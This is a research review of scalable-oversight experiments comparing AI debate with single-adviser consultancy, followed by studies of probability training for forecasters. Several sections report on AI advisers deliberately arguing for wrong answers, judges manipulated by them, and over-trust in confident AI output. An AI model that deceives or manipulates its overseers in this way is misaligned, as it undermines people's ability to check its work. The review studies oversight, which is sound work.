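*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. From a pool of 650 people, the researchers selected 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with sources to cite. Judges gave a verdict and their confidence in it before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. There were 448 sessions in each format.

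| Judges | Debate: accuracy before → after | Consultancy: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate, so debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15 points among the mainstream judges and 5 among the sceptics. The 5-point advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13). The results are therefore good evidence that debate helps people with prior opinions, but weak evidence that it helps one group more than the other.

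Judges' initial opinions did little to protect them from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Judges who started with the right answer still switched about half the time when the consultant argued against it. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, so they were more likely to be talked into a right answer than out of one. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

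The Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. In skill scores, that is 8% and −34%, so judges in consultancies would have done far better by answering 50% every time. If the judges had kept their verdicts but always stated their group's average accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.210 after debates and 0.240 after consultancies, a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.10. Most of debate's advantage on this measure therefore comes from confidence that fits the verdicts better, and a smaller part comes from more accurate verdicts.

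Changes in confidence during the sessions support the same conclusion. When mainstream judges started with a wrong answer and kept it, their confidence rose by 20 points in a consultancy and by 10 in a debate. In these cases, the opponent seems to have limited the rise in confidence but not prevented it. Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

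The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate had an advantage on both topics, ranging from 4 to 10 percentage points. The advantage was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was presumably smaller on climate change.

### Why were some judges too cautious and others too confident?

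The table below collects the main results. How to interpret the accuracy figures depends on whether consultancy is a fair standard of comparison, which is a separate question.

| Experiment | Accuracy, debate / consultancy | Calibration, debate / consultancy | Confidence after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human advisers (2023) | 84% / 74% | ECE 0.11 / 0.17 | Too low below 90%, too high above |
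| Hidden stories, GPT-4 advisers (2023) | 78% / 80% | ECE 0.16 / 0.17 | Too high above 90% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 Turbo advisers (2024) | 88% / 78% | Brier score lower after debate | Too low |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o advisers (2025) | 70% / 60% | Brier score 0.231 / 0.335 | Too high, especially above 80% |

The simplest explanation for the last column is that judges' confidence varies less than their accuracy. Judges who are 80% confident on average will look too cautious in an experiment where they are right 88% of the time and too confident in one where they are right 70% of the time. Khan's results fit this explanation, since accuracy was 10 points higher after debates than after consultancies but confidence was only slightly higher. Judges in the different experiments may therefore have had similar habits in reporting confidence but faced questions of different difficulty.

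Judges' prior opinions probably affect their calibration too. Judges who have not read a story know that they depend on the debaters, which is a reason for caution, whereas judges who have followed the news about COVID-19 have their own evidence. The fact-checkers in Agarwal's experiments gave their own evidence 1.6 times the weight it deserved. If the COVID-19 judges did the same, a debate could correct many of their verdicts and still leave them overconfident in the rest.

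The confidence scales also differed. Khan's judges could not go above 95%, which would have hidden some of the overconfidence that Michael's team found at the top of the scale. This cap can't explain the underconfidence lower down, where judges who said less than 75% were right about 77% of the time. The COVID-19 judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and some gave less than 40 to an answer they had just chosen. With only two possible answers, that would mean they thought the other one more likely. They may have been reporting how strongly they felt instead of a probability, which could have made the Brier scores worse in both formats. The difference between the formats is therefore more trustworthy than either score alone.

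It is harder to tell whether practice made Khan's judges cautious. They had done a great deal of judging before the test, but Michael's judges had practice too, and were told the right answer after every session, yet they were still overconfident above 90%. Khan's team also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same transcripts, and it was consistently overconfident, so the human judges' caution did not come from the transcripts alone.

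No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. An organisation that wants to use debate therefore cannot rely on a correction worked out for other judges. Moving every probability further from 50% would have helped Khan's judges but made the COVID-19 judges worse. Nor can it rely on a confidence threshold chosen for other judges. Accepting only verdicts with at least 75% confidence gave 94% accuracy in Khan's static debates, while in the human debates that Michael's team ran, even a 95% threshold gave only 88%. The organisation would have to test its own judges on questions that have known answers and resemble the ones they will face.

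### Mistakes that better judging could prevent

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose wrongly, and gave each one or more labels for the reasons behind the error. The percentages they report correspond to about 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each label covers only a handful of cases.

| What went wrong | Share of mistaken debates | Share of mistaken consultancies |
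|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest adviser failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |

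Stopping too early defeats the purpose of a debate. After a single round, neither debater has had a chance to answer the other. If a judge changes her mind and stops at once, nobody can respond to her new reasoning. One or both of these mistakes occurred in a third of the debates that judges got wrong. If one more round had corrected all of those judgments, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%, though some of the judges would surely have been wrong anyway.

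The scoring rule should have discouraged early stopping. Each additional round lowered a judge's score by 0.05 points, so a judge who was 90% confident should have continued if she expected to end up just two percentage points more confident. Stopping at 90% after one round therefore suggests that she thought the debaters had almost nothing useful left to say. That is also a form of overconfidence, and training might reduce it. But the researchers suggest that judges may have stopped because another round took time and effort that the scoring rule did not count.

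A rule may prevent this mistake more dependably than training. Michael's team proposed requiring judges to wait at least one more round after the first round or after changing their minds. Khan's team fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to avoid the same mistake. Their judges reached 88% accuracy, but the studies differed in too many other ways to attribute that result to the rule.

Training looks more useful for some of the other mistakes. Judges could learn to reread the question before deciding, or to check that they have an answer to each side's main argument. In feedback meetings, the participants in Michael's experiment worked out some tactics for consultancies, such as making up a plausible story in favour of the other answer and asking the consultant to disprove it. They also asked for more of the text around a quotation, to look for anything the consultant had left out. The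 researchers did not test whether people who learned these tactics became more accurate or better calibrated.

Even perfect judging would not have prevented every mistake, because honest debaters sometimes presented the evidence poorly. In nearly half the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In the debates between AIs that Khan's judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of cases, while the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25%.

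## How much of debate's advantage comes from the baseline it is compared with?

In the COVID-19 experiment, more than half of debate's advantage came from the baseline, consultancy, which left judges with worse probabilities than they started with. In the debates about hidden stories, the share depends on whether one counts the judges' time. Researchers have also compared debate with stronger baselines, mostly using AI models in place of human judges. In those tests, debate's lead in overall accuracy often shrinks and sometimes disappears, but debate still tends to help judges reject wrong answers.

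### Why is the consultant wrong half the time?

Michael and colleagues deliberately made the consultant wrong half the time, as a worst case of training on human approval. This also gave judges the same 50-50 starting point as a debate and produced plenty of wrong cases to study. If the consultant were right 95% of the time, they would need about 1,000 sessions to see 50 wrong ones. The team accepts that a real system may be right more than half the time.

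A debate always includes someone arguing for the right answer, while a consultancy includes one only half the time. Debate could therefore outperform consultancy even if the debaters never responded to each other. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* shows how much the baseline depends on how often the consultant defends the right answer. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of consultancies where the consultant defended it, and in 37% of the others. At those rates, a consultant who was right 70% of the time would have brought judges to 70% accuracy, the same as debate. The human consultants in the hidden-story experiment would have had to be right about 86% of the time to match debate. Both estimates are rough because the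 rates would probably change. Judges would trust a consultant more if they knew he was usually right, and the questions that an AI gets wrong by itself are probably harder than average.

### Compared with saying 50% every time

A judge can always ignore the advisers and answer 50%. The table compares that option with what judges achieved. The log scores without the penalty exclude the 0.05 points judges lost for each round.

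| Experiment | Measure | Always 50% | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| Hidden stories, human advisers | Log score with penalty (higher is better) | −1 | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Hidden stories, human advisers | Log score without penalty | −1 | −0.76 | −1.04 |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 advisers | Log score without penalty | −1 | −1.01 | −0.95 |

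*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* does not state whether its Brier scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2, but only the 0 to 1 scale is plausible. Judges who were right 70% of the time and always gave 70% as their confidence would score 0.21 on that scale and 0.42 on the 0 to 2 scale. Overconfident judges with the same accuracy could hardly have scored as low as 0.231 on the 0 to 2 scale.

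On the 0 to 1 scale, most of the gap between the formats comes from consultancy judges doing worse than a constant 50%. Consultancy also accounts for most of the gap when judges are compared with their own starting points. Their Brier scores were 0.272 before debates and 0.266 before consultancies, both slightly worse than a constant 50% would score. Debate improved the score by 0.041 and consultancy worsened it by 0.069, so harm from consultancy makes up 63% of the difference between the formats.

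The COVID-19 judges were not randomly assigned to the two formats, either. All 68 did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before hearing the arguments, the debate judges scored no better on the claims. But careful, practised judges may benefit more from a debate, which would make the format look better than it is.

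In the hidden-story experiment, the conclusion depends on whether scores include the penalty for each round. With the penalty, debate judges scored 0.11 points above a constant guess of 50% and consultancy judges scored 0.24 below it, so about two thirds of the gap was harm from consultancy. Without it, debate judges were 0.24 points above and consultancy judges only 0.04 below, so most of the gap was a gain from debate. The score without the penalty better measures what judges learned, while the score with it is closer to what matters to an organisation that pays reviewers by the hour, although the right penalty per round would depend on the work.

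Even before the penalty, judges with GPT-4 advisers did no better after debates than if they had always answered 50%, and barely better after consultancies. They were right about four times out of five, but their confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit.

### Does the format reward telling the truth?

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judges' accuracy is the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to train honest systems. They imagine a format in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. In the imagined format, the judge would therefore be over 90% accurate with no oversight, but would also believe a dishonest AI's wrong answers.

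Their alternative measures how much better an adviser does by defending the truth. It is the natural logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer after an adviser has argued for it, minus the natural logarithm of the judge's probability for the false answer after an adviser has argued for that. If those probabilities are 80% and 60%, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. A positive number means that an adviser does better by arguing for the truth than by lying, however often the adviser lies.

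A simpler version of this measure can be calculated from the COVID-19 results. Judges sided with 84% of the consultants who defended the right answer and 63% of those who defended the wrong one, a difference of 21 percentage points. In debates, the side defending the right answer won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, a difference of 40 points. A system trained on these judges' approval would have had about twice as much to gain from honesty in a debate as it would as a consultant.

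With an even split, this difference is always twice the judges' accuracy minus 100 points, so it contains the same information as the accuracy figures. That is a good reason to use a consultant who is wrong half the time as the baseline. Such a consultant is a poor stand-in for an AI that is usually right, but the comparison with debate shows which format would reward truth more in training.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their own measure on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and some of the advisers using a calculator. Debate rewarded truth most. Consultancy did worse than both the judge's unaided opinion and a format where the judge read one argument and could not reply. The researchers suggest that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. This was a small demonstration with one AI judge, so it is weak evidence about whether people should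 question their advisers.

### What if the adviser chooses its own answer?

An organisation checking an existing AI system needs a different comparison. Its reviewers could answer without help or read the system's argument for the answer it chose, a format called open consultancy. Debate is worth the extra effort only if it works better than both of these options.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with ordinary consultancy and with a judge answering alone, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Four AI models served as judges, most of them weaker than Gemini Pro 1.5, which played the advisers. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task. Its advantage over a judge answering alone depended on whether the advisers had information the judge lacked. When only the advisers could see an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did better still when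 they read the article themselves.

Results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where no article was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after debates than alone (p = 0.04), while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. The weakest judge did worse after debates, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself. Debate's success with hidden articles may therefore depend heavily on the debaters' quotations, which gave judges evidence they could not otherwise see.

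In open consultancy, where the AI adviser chooses which answer to argue for, advisers picked the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. To compare debate with open consultancy, Kenton and his co-authors looked at how judges treated the side of the debate that the AI would have chosen. When the article was hidden from judges, they were more accurate after open consultancy than after debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice after a debate.

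An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an adviser is right 85% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the adviser's right answers and rejects 20% of the wrong ones, so she is correct 84% of the time. In debate, she accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 55% of the wrong ones, so she is correct 81% of the time. She is less accurate overall with debate but catches nearly three times as many mistakes. If the adviser were right less than 78% of the time, debate would also make her more accurate overall. An organisation might prefer debate even with a much better adviser if accepting a wrong answer would harm it far more than rejecting a right one.

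### Tests with people and an adviser who is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments with human judges who knew that the AI they were working with was right most of the time. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They stated a probability, talked to GPT-3.5 and then revised their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 got three of the four right. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

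People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Neither group beat the 75% they would have got by always following GPT-3.5, and the planned test showed no significant benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

However, the arguments worsened Brier scores from 0.329 to 0.376. These figures are probably on the 0 to 2 scale, because on the 0 to 1 scale both groups would have done better by claiming complete certainty every time. On the 0 to 1 scale, they would be 0.165 and 0.188. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not seen the arguments trusted GPT-3.5 more, and it was usually right. Doubt that protects a judge from a consultant who is wrong half the time can therefore make her probabilities worse when the adviser is right three times out of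 four.

Their second experiment gave people more time and let them check answers online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer. The list did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%.

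People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and his co-authors attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant might look up several claims in a wrong answer, find that some were true, and trust the conclusion more. Offering a later group $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

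Ten more people did the same research without AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and the best two, with 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI lowered good researchers' scores, but the result suggests that an overseer might do better to investigate before reading the system's answer.

Neither experiment tested a full debate in which each side answers the other. Recchia and his co-authors knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any such format had beaten open consultancy.

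### Do the advisers have to answer each other?

Some of debate's benefit might come from hearing both sides, even without rebuttal. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated this effect from that of rebuttal, using an AI judge and 433 questions about stories the judge could not see. They had trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human judgments from earlier experiments, partly because the model agreed with consultants 72% of the time before this training.

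| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate sessions, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants' cases side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Averaging helps because it cancels out a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. Suppose she gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing its advocate, and answer B a 70% chance after hearing B's. The second estimate implies a 30% chance for A, so the average for A is 55%. She now slightly favours A but is properly unsure, whereas she would have been 70% confident in B if she had heard only B's advocate.

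Hearing both sides therefore accounted for seven of the nine points of accuracy separating a debate from a single consultant. The other two may not come from rebuttals, because one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-round ones, and the debaters had been trained differently from the consultants. During that training, the debaters used more quotations and the judge became four points more accurate, while training the consultants brought no such improvement. Having an opponent may matter more for what an AI learns to say during training than for how a judge assesses a finished debate.

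In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used the stricter baseline of open consultancy, again with AI judges. One AI solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores poorly.

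Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairs of models and made no clear difference in two. In one of the three pairs where the score rose, a simpler judge prompt cut the gain from 14 points to 7. Elasky and colleagues say that some of the original gap came from a poor result for consultancy, so even a fairer baseline can exaggerate the benefit if the judge's instructions do not suit that baseline.

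When the critic helped, it gave the judge something specific to check. In one problem, a program had to build a tree of n connected points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested testing three points with a total of 3. The judge worked out that three points need a total of at least 5 and rejected the program.

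In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it. In the successful pairs, the critic's opening message worked as well as a full debate and led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. When the judge can inspect a finished answer, one good objection may therefore provide most of the benefit of a debate with less effort. These experiments did not test whether this is also true for people.

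### Did debate improve calibration or only accuracy?

The choice of baseline affects calibration figures as well as accuracy, because judges whose confidence stays the same look less overconfident when more of their verdicts are right. Average overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a study that reports the two separately shows how much each contributed to a change in overconfidence. These averages can still hide errors that cancel out, such as too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones.

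A stricter test would compare the formats at equal accuracy. With the COVID-19 data, researchers could give more weight to the consultancies where the consultant defended the right answer, until judges were right 70% of the time in both formats. If the consultancy judges still had the larger calibration error, their lower accuracy in the original data could not fully explain the difference.

Researchers could also use half the sessions in each format to estimate a correction to the judges' stated confidence, then apply it to the other half. If debate's lead in Brier score disappeared, an organisation could get the same benefit by correcting judges' stated confidence without using debate. If the lead remained, debate would be helping judges pick the right answer or recognise which of their verdicts were doubtful. Replacing every stated confidence with the group's average accuracy, as in the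 earlier calculation for the COVID-19 judges, is a cruder version of this test because it also discards what the judges knew about which verdicts were doubtful.

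## Does a short course in probabilistic reasoning improve forecasters' calibration?

In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, a course of no more than an hour roughly halved forecasters' average overconfidence for the rest of the forecasting year. The course did more to help people tell likely events from unlikely ones than to correct their confidence, and trained forecasters were still often wrong when they claimed to be certain. A 2026 analysis of newcomers to the same tournament found that the course changed how they explained their forecasts but not how accurate the forecasts were, which casts doubt on the gain in accuracy.

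A short course in probabilistic reasoning is meant to help judges use the information they already have, whereas a debate gives them more information. Such a course might therefore suit people who check AI outputs without advisers, such as Agarwal's overconfident fact-checkers.

### How the project tested the course

Mellers and colleagues describe the first two years of the tournament, in which people gave probabilities for 199 questions about world events. The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

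In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to a course in probability, a course in building scenarios, or no course. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions in an online team. This produced nine groups of about 177 people each. In the second year, the researchers dropped the scenario course and reassigned the people who had taken it, some of them to the untrained group. Including people with scenario training in the untrained group would tend to make the probability course look less effective than it was.

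Forecasters earned $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they answered at least 25 questions, regardless of their accuracy. Accurate forecasters gained status, because leaderboards showed the Brier scores of the top 10% in each group. Most forecasters answered far more than 25 questions, with an average of 48 in the first year and 65 in the second.

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so they could have earned good average scores by picking easy ones. For the main comparisons, the researchers therefore measured each score against other people's scores on the same question.

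### What the course taught

The probability course was online and took about 45 minutes, and forecasters could return to it at any time. It taught them to start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and to average estimates from different sources such as polls, models and expert panels. It also warned them about overconfidence, confirmation bias and ignoring base rates. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change.

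One exercise in the second year's version asked whether the House of Saud would still rule Saudi Arabia on 1 March 2013. Someone who knew nothing about the country might say 50%. But the family had ruled for 80 years, and the course put the chance that such a long-lived autocracy survives another year at about 90%. The forecaster should start there and then adjust for specific facts, such as the king's poor health. Suppose he has a 25% chance of dying before the deadline, and the regime has a 20% chance of collapsing if he dies and a 10% chance if he lives. The chance of collapse is then

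0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%.

The worrying news about the king therefore lowers the chance of survival only from 90% to 87.5%.

The course's example of averaging was estimating the chance of an Iranian nuclear test. If one school of experts puts the chance between 30% and 60% and another between 1% and 20%, a forecaster with no reason to prefer either can average the midpoints of the two ranges, which gives about 28%.

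The course's advice on overconfidence relied on the scoring rule. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 if the event happens, but worsens it by 0.17 if it doesn't. The change improves the expected score only when the true chance is above 94.5%. The course also warned against the opposite mistake of forecasting 50% on every unfamiliar topic.

At the end of the course, people judged 30 general-knowledge statements true or false, gave their confidence in each answer and saw how well calibrated they had been. Because the course combined teaching with a little practice and feedback, we cannot tell from the tournament how much each contributed.

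### Trained forecasters were more accurate

The table gives average Brier scores, halved as before, for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Solo forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no course | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, scenario course | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.145 |
| Year 1, probability course | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
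| Year 2, no course | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, probability course | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |

In the middle weeks of Year 1, the probability course improved the score from 0.200 to 0.180, which raised the skill score from 20% to 28%. Waiting for news helped more than the course did, as untrained forecasters improved by 0.065 between the first week and the last. The course helped less in the last week, perhaps because base rates matter most when there is little news.

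These averages do not adjust for people's choice of questions, but the course also improved accuracy in the comparisons that do (p < .001 in both years). The effect of the probability course also remained clear in both years when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question, so trained people did not do better merely because they forecast later or revised more often.

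### How much of the gain was calibration?

The direct evidence that the course improved calibration is weak. In Year 1, the differences between the training groups had a p-value of .04. In Year 2, the published figure is p < .05, but the reported test statistic, F(1, 938) = 3.78, corresponds to about .052. Resolution improved much more clearly, with p < .001 in both years.

The calibration measure may have hidden some of the improvement. The researchers sorted forecasts into bins about 5 percentage points wide, and the average forecaster in Year 1 made about 70 forecasts, or about six per bin. If the researchers scored each person separately, as the degrees of freedom suggest, chance alone would have produced large gaps between confidence and accuracy, even for someone perfectly calibrated.

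In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that trained forecasters were less overconfident than untrained ones. They combined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years, and compared people's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often those outcomes occurred. Untrained people working alone were 64.9% confident on average and right 60.7% of the time, which is 4.3 points of overconfidence (the percentages are rounded). Trained people were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time, which is 2.0 points of overconfidence. About 60% of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. The benefit did not fade as the year went on.

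Training halved overconfidence, but overconfidence was small to begin with. Someone who is 4.3 points too confident in every forecast has a calibration error of 0.043², or 0.0018, and at 2.0 points the error is 0.0004. The difference of 0.0014 is much smaller than trained solo forecasters' lead of 0.01 to 0.02 in the table above. Errors can cancel out in an average, so better calibration may have contributed more than this. Even so, most of the gain in accuracy probably came from better resolution.

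People who start out more overconfident might gain more from the course. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who read GPT-3.5's explanations had confidence that was off by 26 points on average, mostly because it was too high. But they were overconfident about the AI's answers, and the forecasting course did not teach people to spot flaws in fluent explanations.

### Where the course did not help

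Forecasters claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Moore and colleagues found this drop in accuracy among both trained and untrained people, even though the second year's course had told people almost never to say 0% or 100%. According to Mellers and colleagues, forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

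The judges in Michael's human debates had the same weakness. A cap on confidence, like the 95% limit in Khan's experiment, would reduce the resulting error without any training. If forecasters had said 95% each time they said 100%, the Brier score on those forecasts would have improved from 0.160 to 0.147, and if they had said 84%, it would have improved to 0.134.

The forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, so the extra information did not make them more overconfident. Recchia's freelancers, by contrast, grew more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched them, even when the answers were wrong. This difference may have little to do with training, because the forecasters had no AI answer to defend and saw their scores regularly.

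Moore and colleagues also asked people to rate their own expertise on each question. Those who rated themselves higher were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated. An organisation that sends each AI output to the reviewer who claims to know most about the topic may therefore gain less than it expects.

### Four years of training

The project trained new forecasters for two more years and expanded the course, which still took no more than an hour. The later version, known by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, added advice on choosing which questions to answer and a section on political science covering the main political players, international norms and unlikely events.

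Adding material to the course did not make it more effective. Among solo forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, training improved Brier scores by 10% in Year 1, 12% in Year 2, 6% in Year 3 and 7% in Year 4. All four gains were statistically significant, but the two smaller ones came after the material was added. In this Year 1 sample, the scenario course did as well as the probability course, with a gain of 11%. The probability course had done better in the larger sample that included teams, so it is unclear how much the exact content matters.

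When trained forecasters explained a forecast in Year 4, they could tick boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used. They ticked at least one for 69% of 6,714 explanations. Forecasts that used a comparison class were more accurate than average, while the political principles made no difference. Forecasts whose explanations mentioned a post-mortem were less accurate, probably because people write post-mortems after getting something wrong. Comparison classes may be the most useful part of the course, but better forecasters may just be more inclined to use them.

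People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in the first three years. In Years 1 and 3, the course seems to have worked partly by encouraging people to return to the same questions, but there was no clear sign of this in Years 2 and 4. Taking part in an earlier year did not alone make people more accurate. People who scored higher on tests of reasoning and numeracy made better forecasts, but after Year 1 there was no sign that the course helped them more or less than anyone else.

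### Does the result replicate?

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a similar course in a later IARPA tournament. This time the forecasters were 547 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who forecast world events over eight months in 2019. Many of them could see predictions from statistical models. Workers earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. In their second active week, some took a course of about 30 minutes, presented as a cartoon story. It covered probability, how the statistical models worked, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. The others read popular articles about forecasting that contained no practical tips.

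After the course, trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones by 0.56 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than about 71% of untrained people. Benjamin and colleagues checked that the trained group had not been more accurate before the course. Their untrained group also had something to read, which makes the design stronger in one respect than the Good Judgment Project's, where untrained people received nothing. But they do not say whether the gain came from calibration or resolution.

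People who saw an animated version of the course were more accurate than those who saw a static one (p < .001). They also attempted about 5% more questions and made slightly more forecasts on each. The animation may have held their attention better or made them more willing to work at the task.

The newer analysis, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used the AI model GPT-4o to score forecasters' written explanations from the original tournament for 60 patterns of reasoning. It compared 214 trained newcomers from Years 2 to 4 with 199 untrained ones. The trained newcomers wrote longer explanations, averaging 42.5 words compared with 29. Even after allowing for length, five patterns were more common in their explanations, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts, which the course encouraged.

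Trained and untrained newcomers were almost equally accurate, differing by 0.01 standard deviations (p = .89). In Year 2 alone, the trained newcomers were more accurate by 0.34 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .15).

The table puts all these comparisons on the same scale. For the first four rows, the gain is the gap between the two groups divided by the spread of individual scores.

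| Comparison | Trained / untrained | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, Year 1, solo | 119 / 152 | 0.5 |
| Good Judgment Project, Year 2, solo | 205 / 194 | 0.6 |
| Good Judgment Project, Year 3, solo | 97 / 116 | 0.3 |
| Good Judgment Project, Year 4, solo | 131 / 102 | 0.3 |
| Hybrid tournament, 2019 | not stated | 0.56 |
| Good Judgment Project newcomers, Years 2 to 4 | 214 / 199 | 0.01 |

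### Why did the newcomers not improve?

The sample of 413 newcomers was large enough to show a benefit, since the 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.20 excludes even the smaller gains of Years 3 and 4. The Year 2 result is much less certain. Its size and p-value imply only about 70 newcomers, and a true gain of 0.6 in that year would be compatible with the data. The conflict is therefore mainly about Years 3 and 4.

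The mix of newcomers had also changed by then. After Year 2, IARPA stopped funding the other four research groups, and some of their forecasters joined the Good Judgment Project. Others joined after reading about it in the press. Some untrained newcomers may therefore have already known much of what the course taught, which would shrink its apparent effect and could explain why the gains among solo forecasters were smaller in those years. No one has tested this, and it doesn't explain why trained newcomers still wrote noticeably different explanations.

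Forecasters' choice of questions could have exaggerated the gains in the earlier analyses. In each of the first three years, trained solo forecasters attempted between 11% and 17% fewer questions than untrained ones. Comparing people on the same question corrects for the question's difficulty, but not for how well it suited each person. If an economist skips the questions about border clashes, her average score will improve without any improvement in her judgment. The Year 3 course also told people to choose questions where they had an advantage. An overseer with a fixed list of outputs to check could follow that advice only by declining to judge some of them.

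Question choice cannot easily explain why the newcomers failed to improve, because they also chose their own questions. Differences in effort don't explain it well either. In Year 4, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and untrained ones 4.1, which was not a significant difference.

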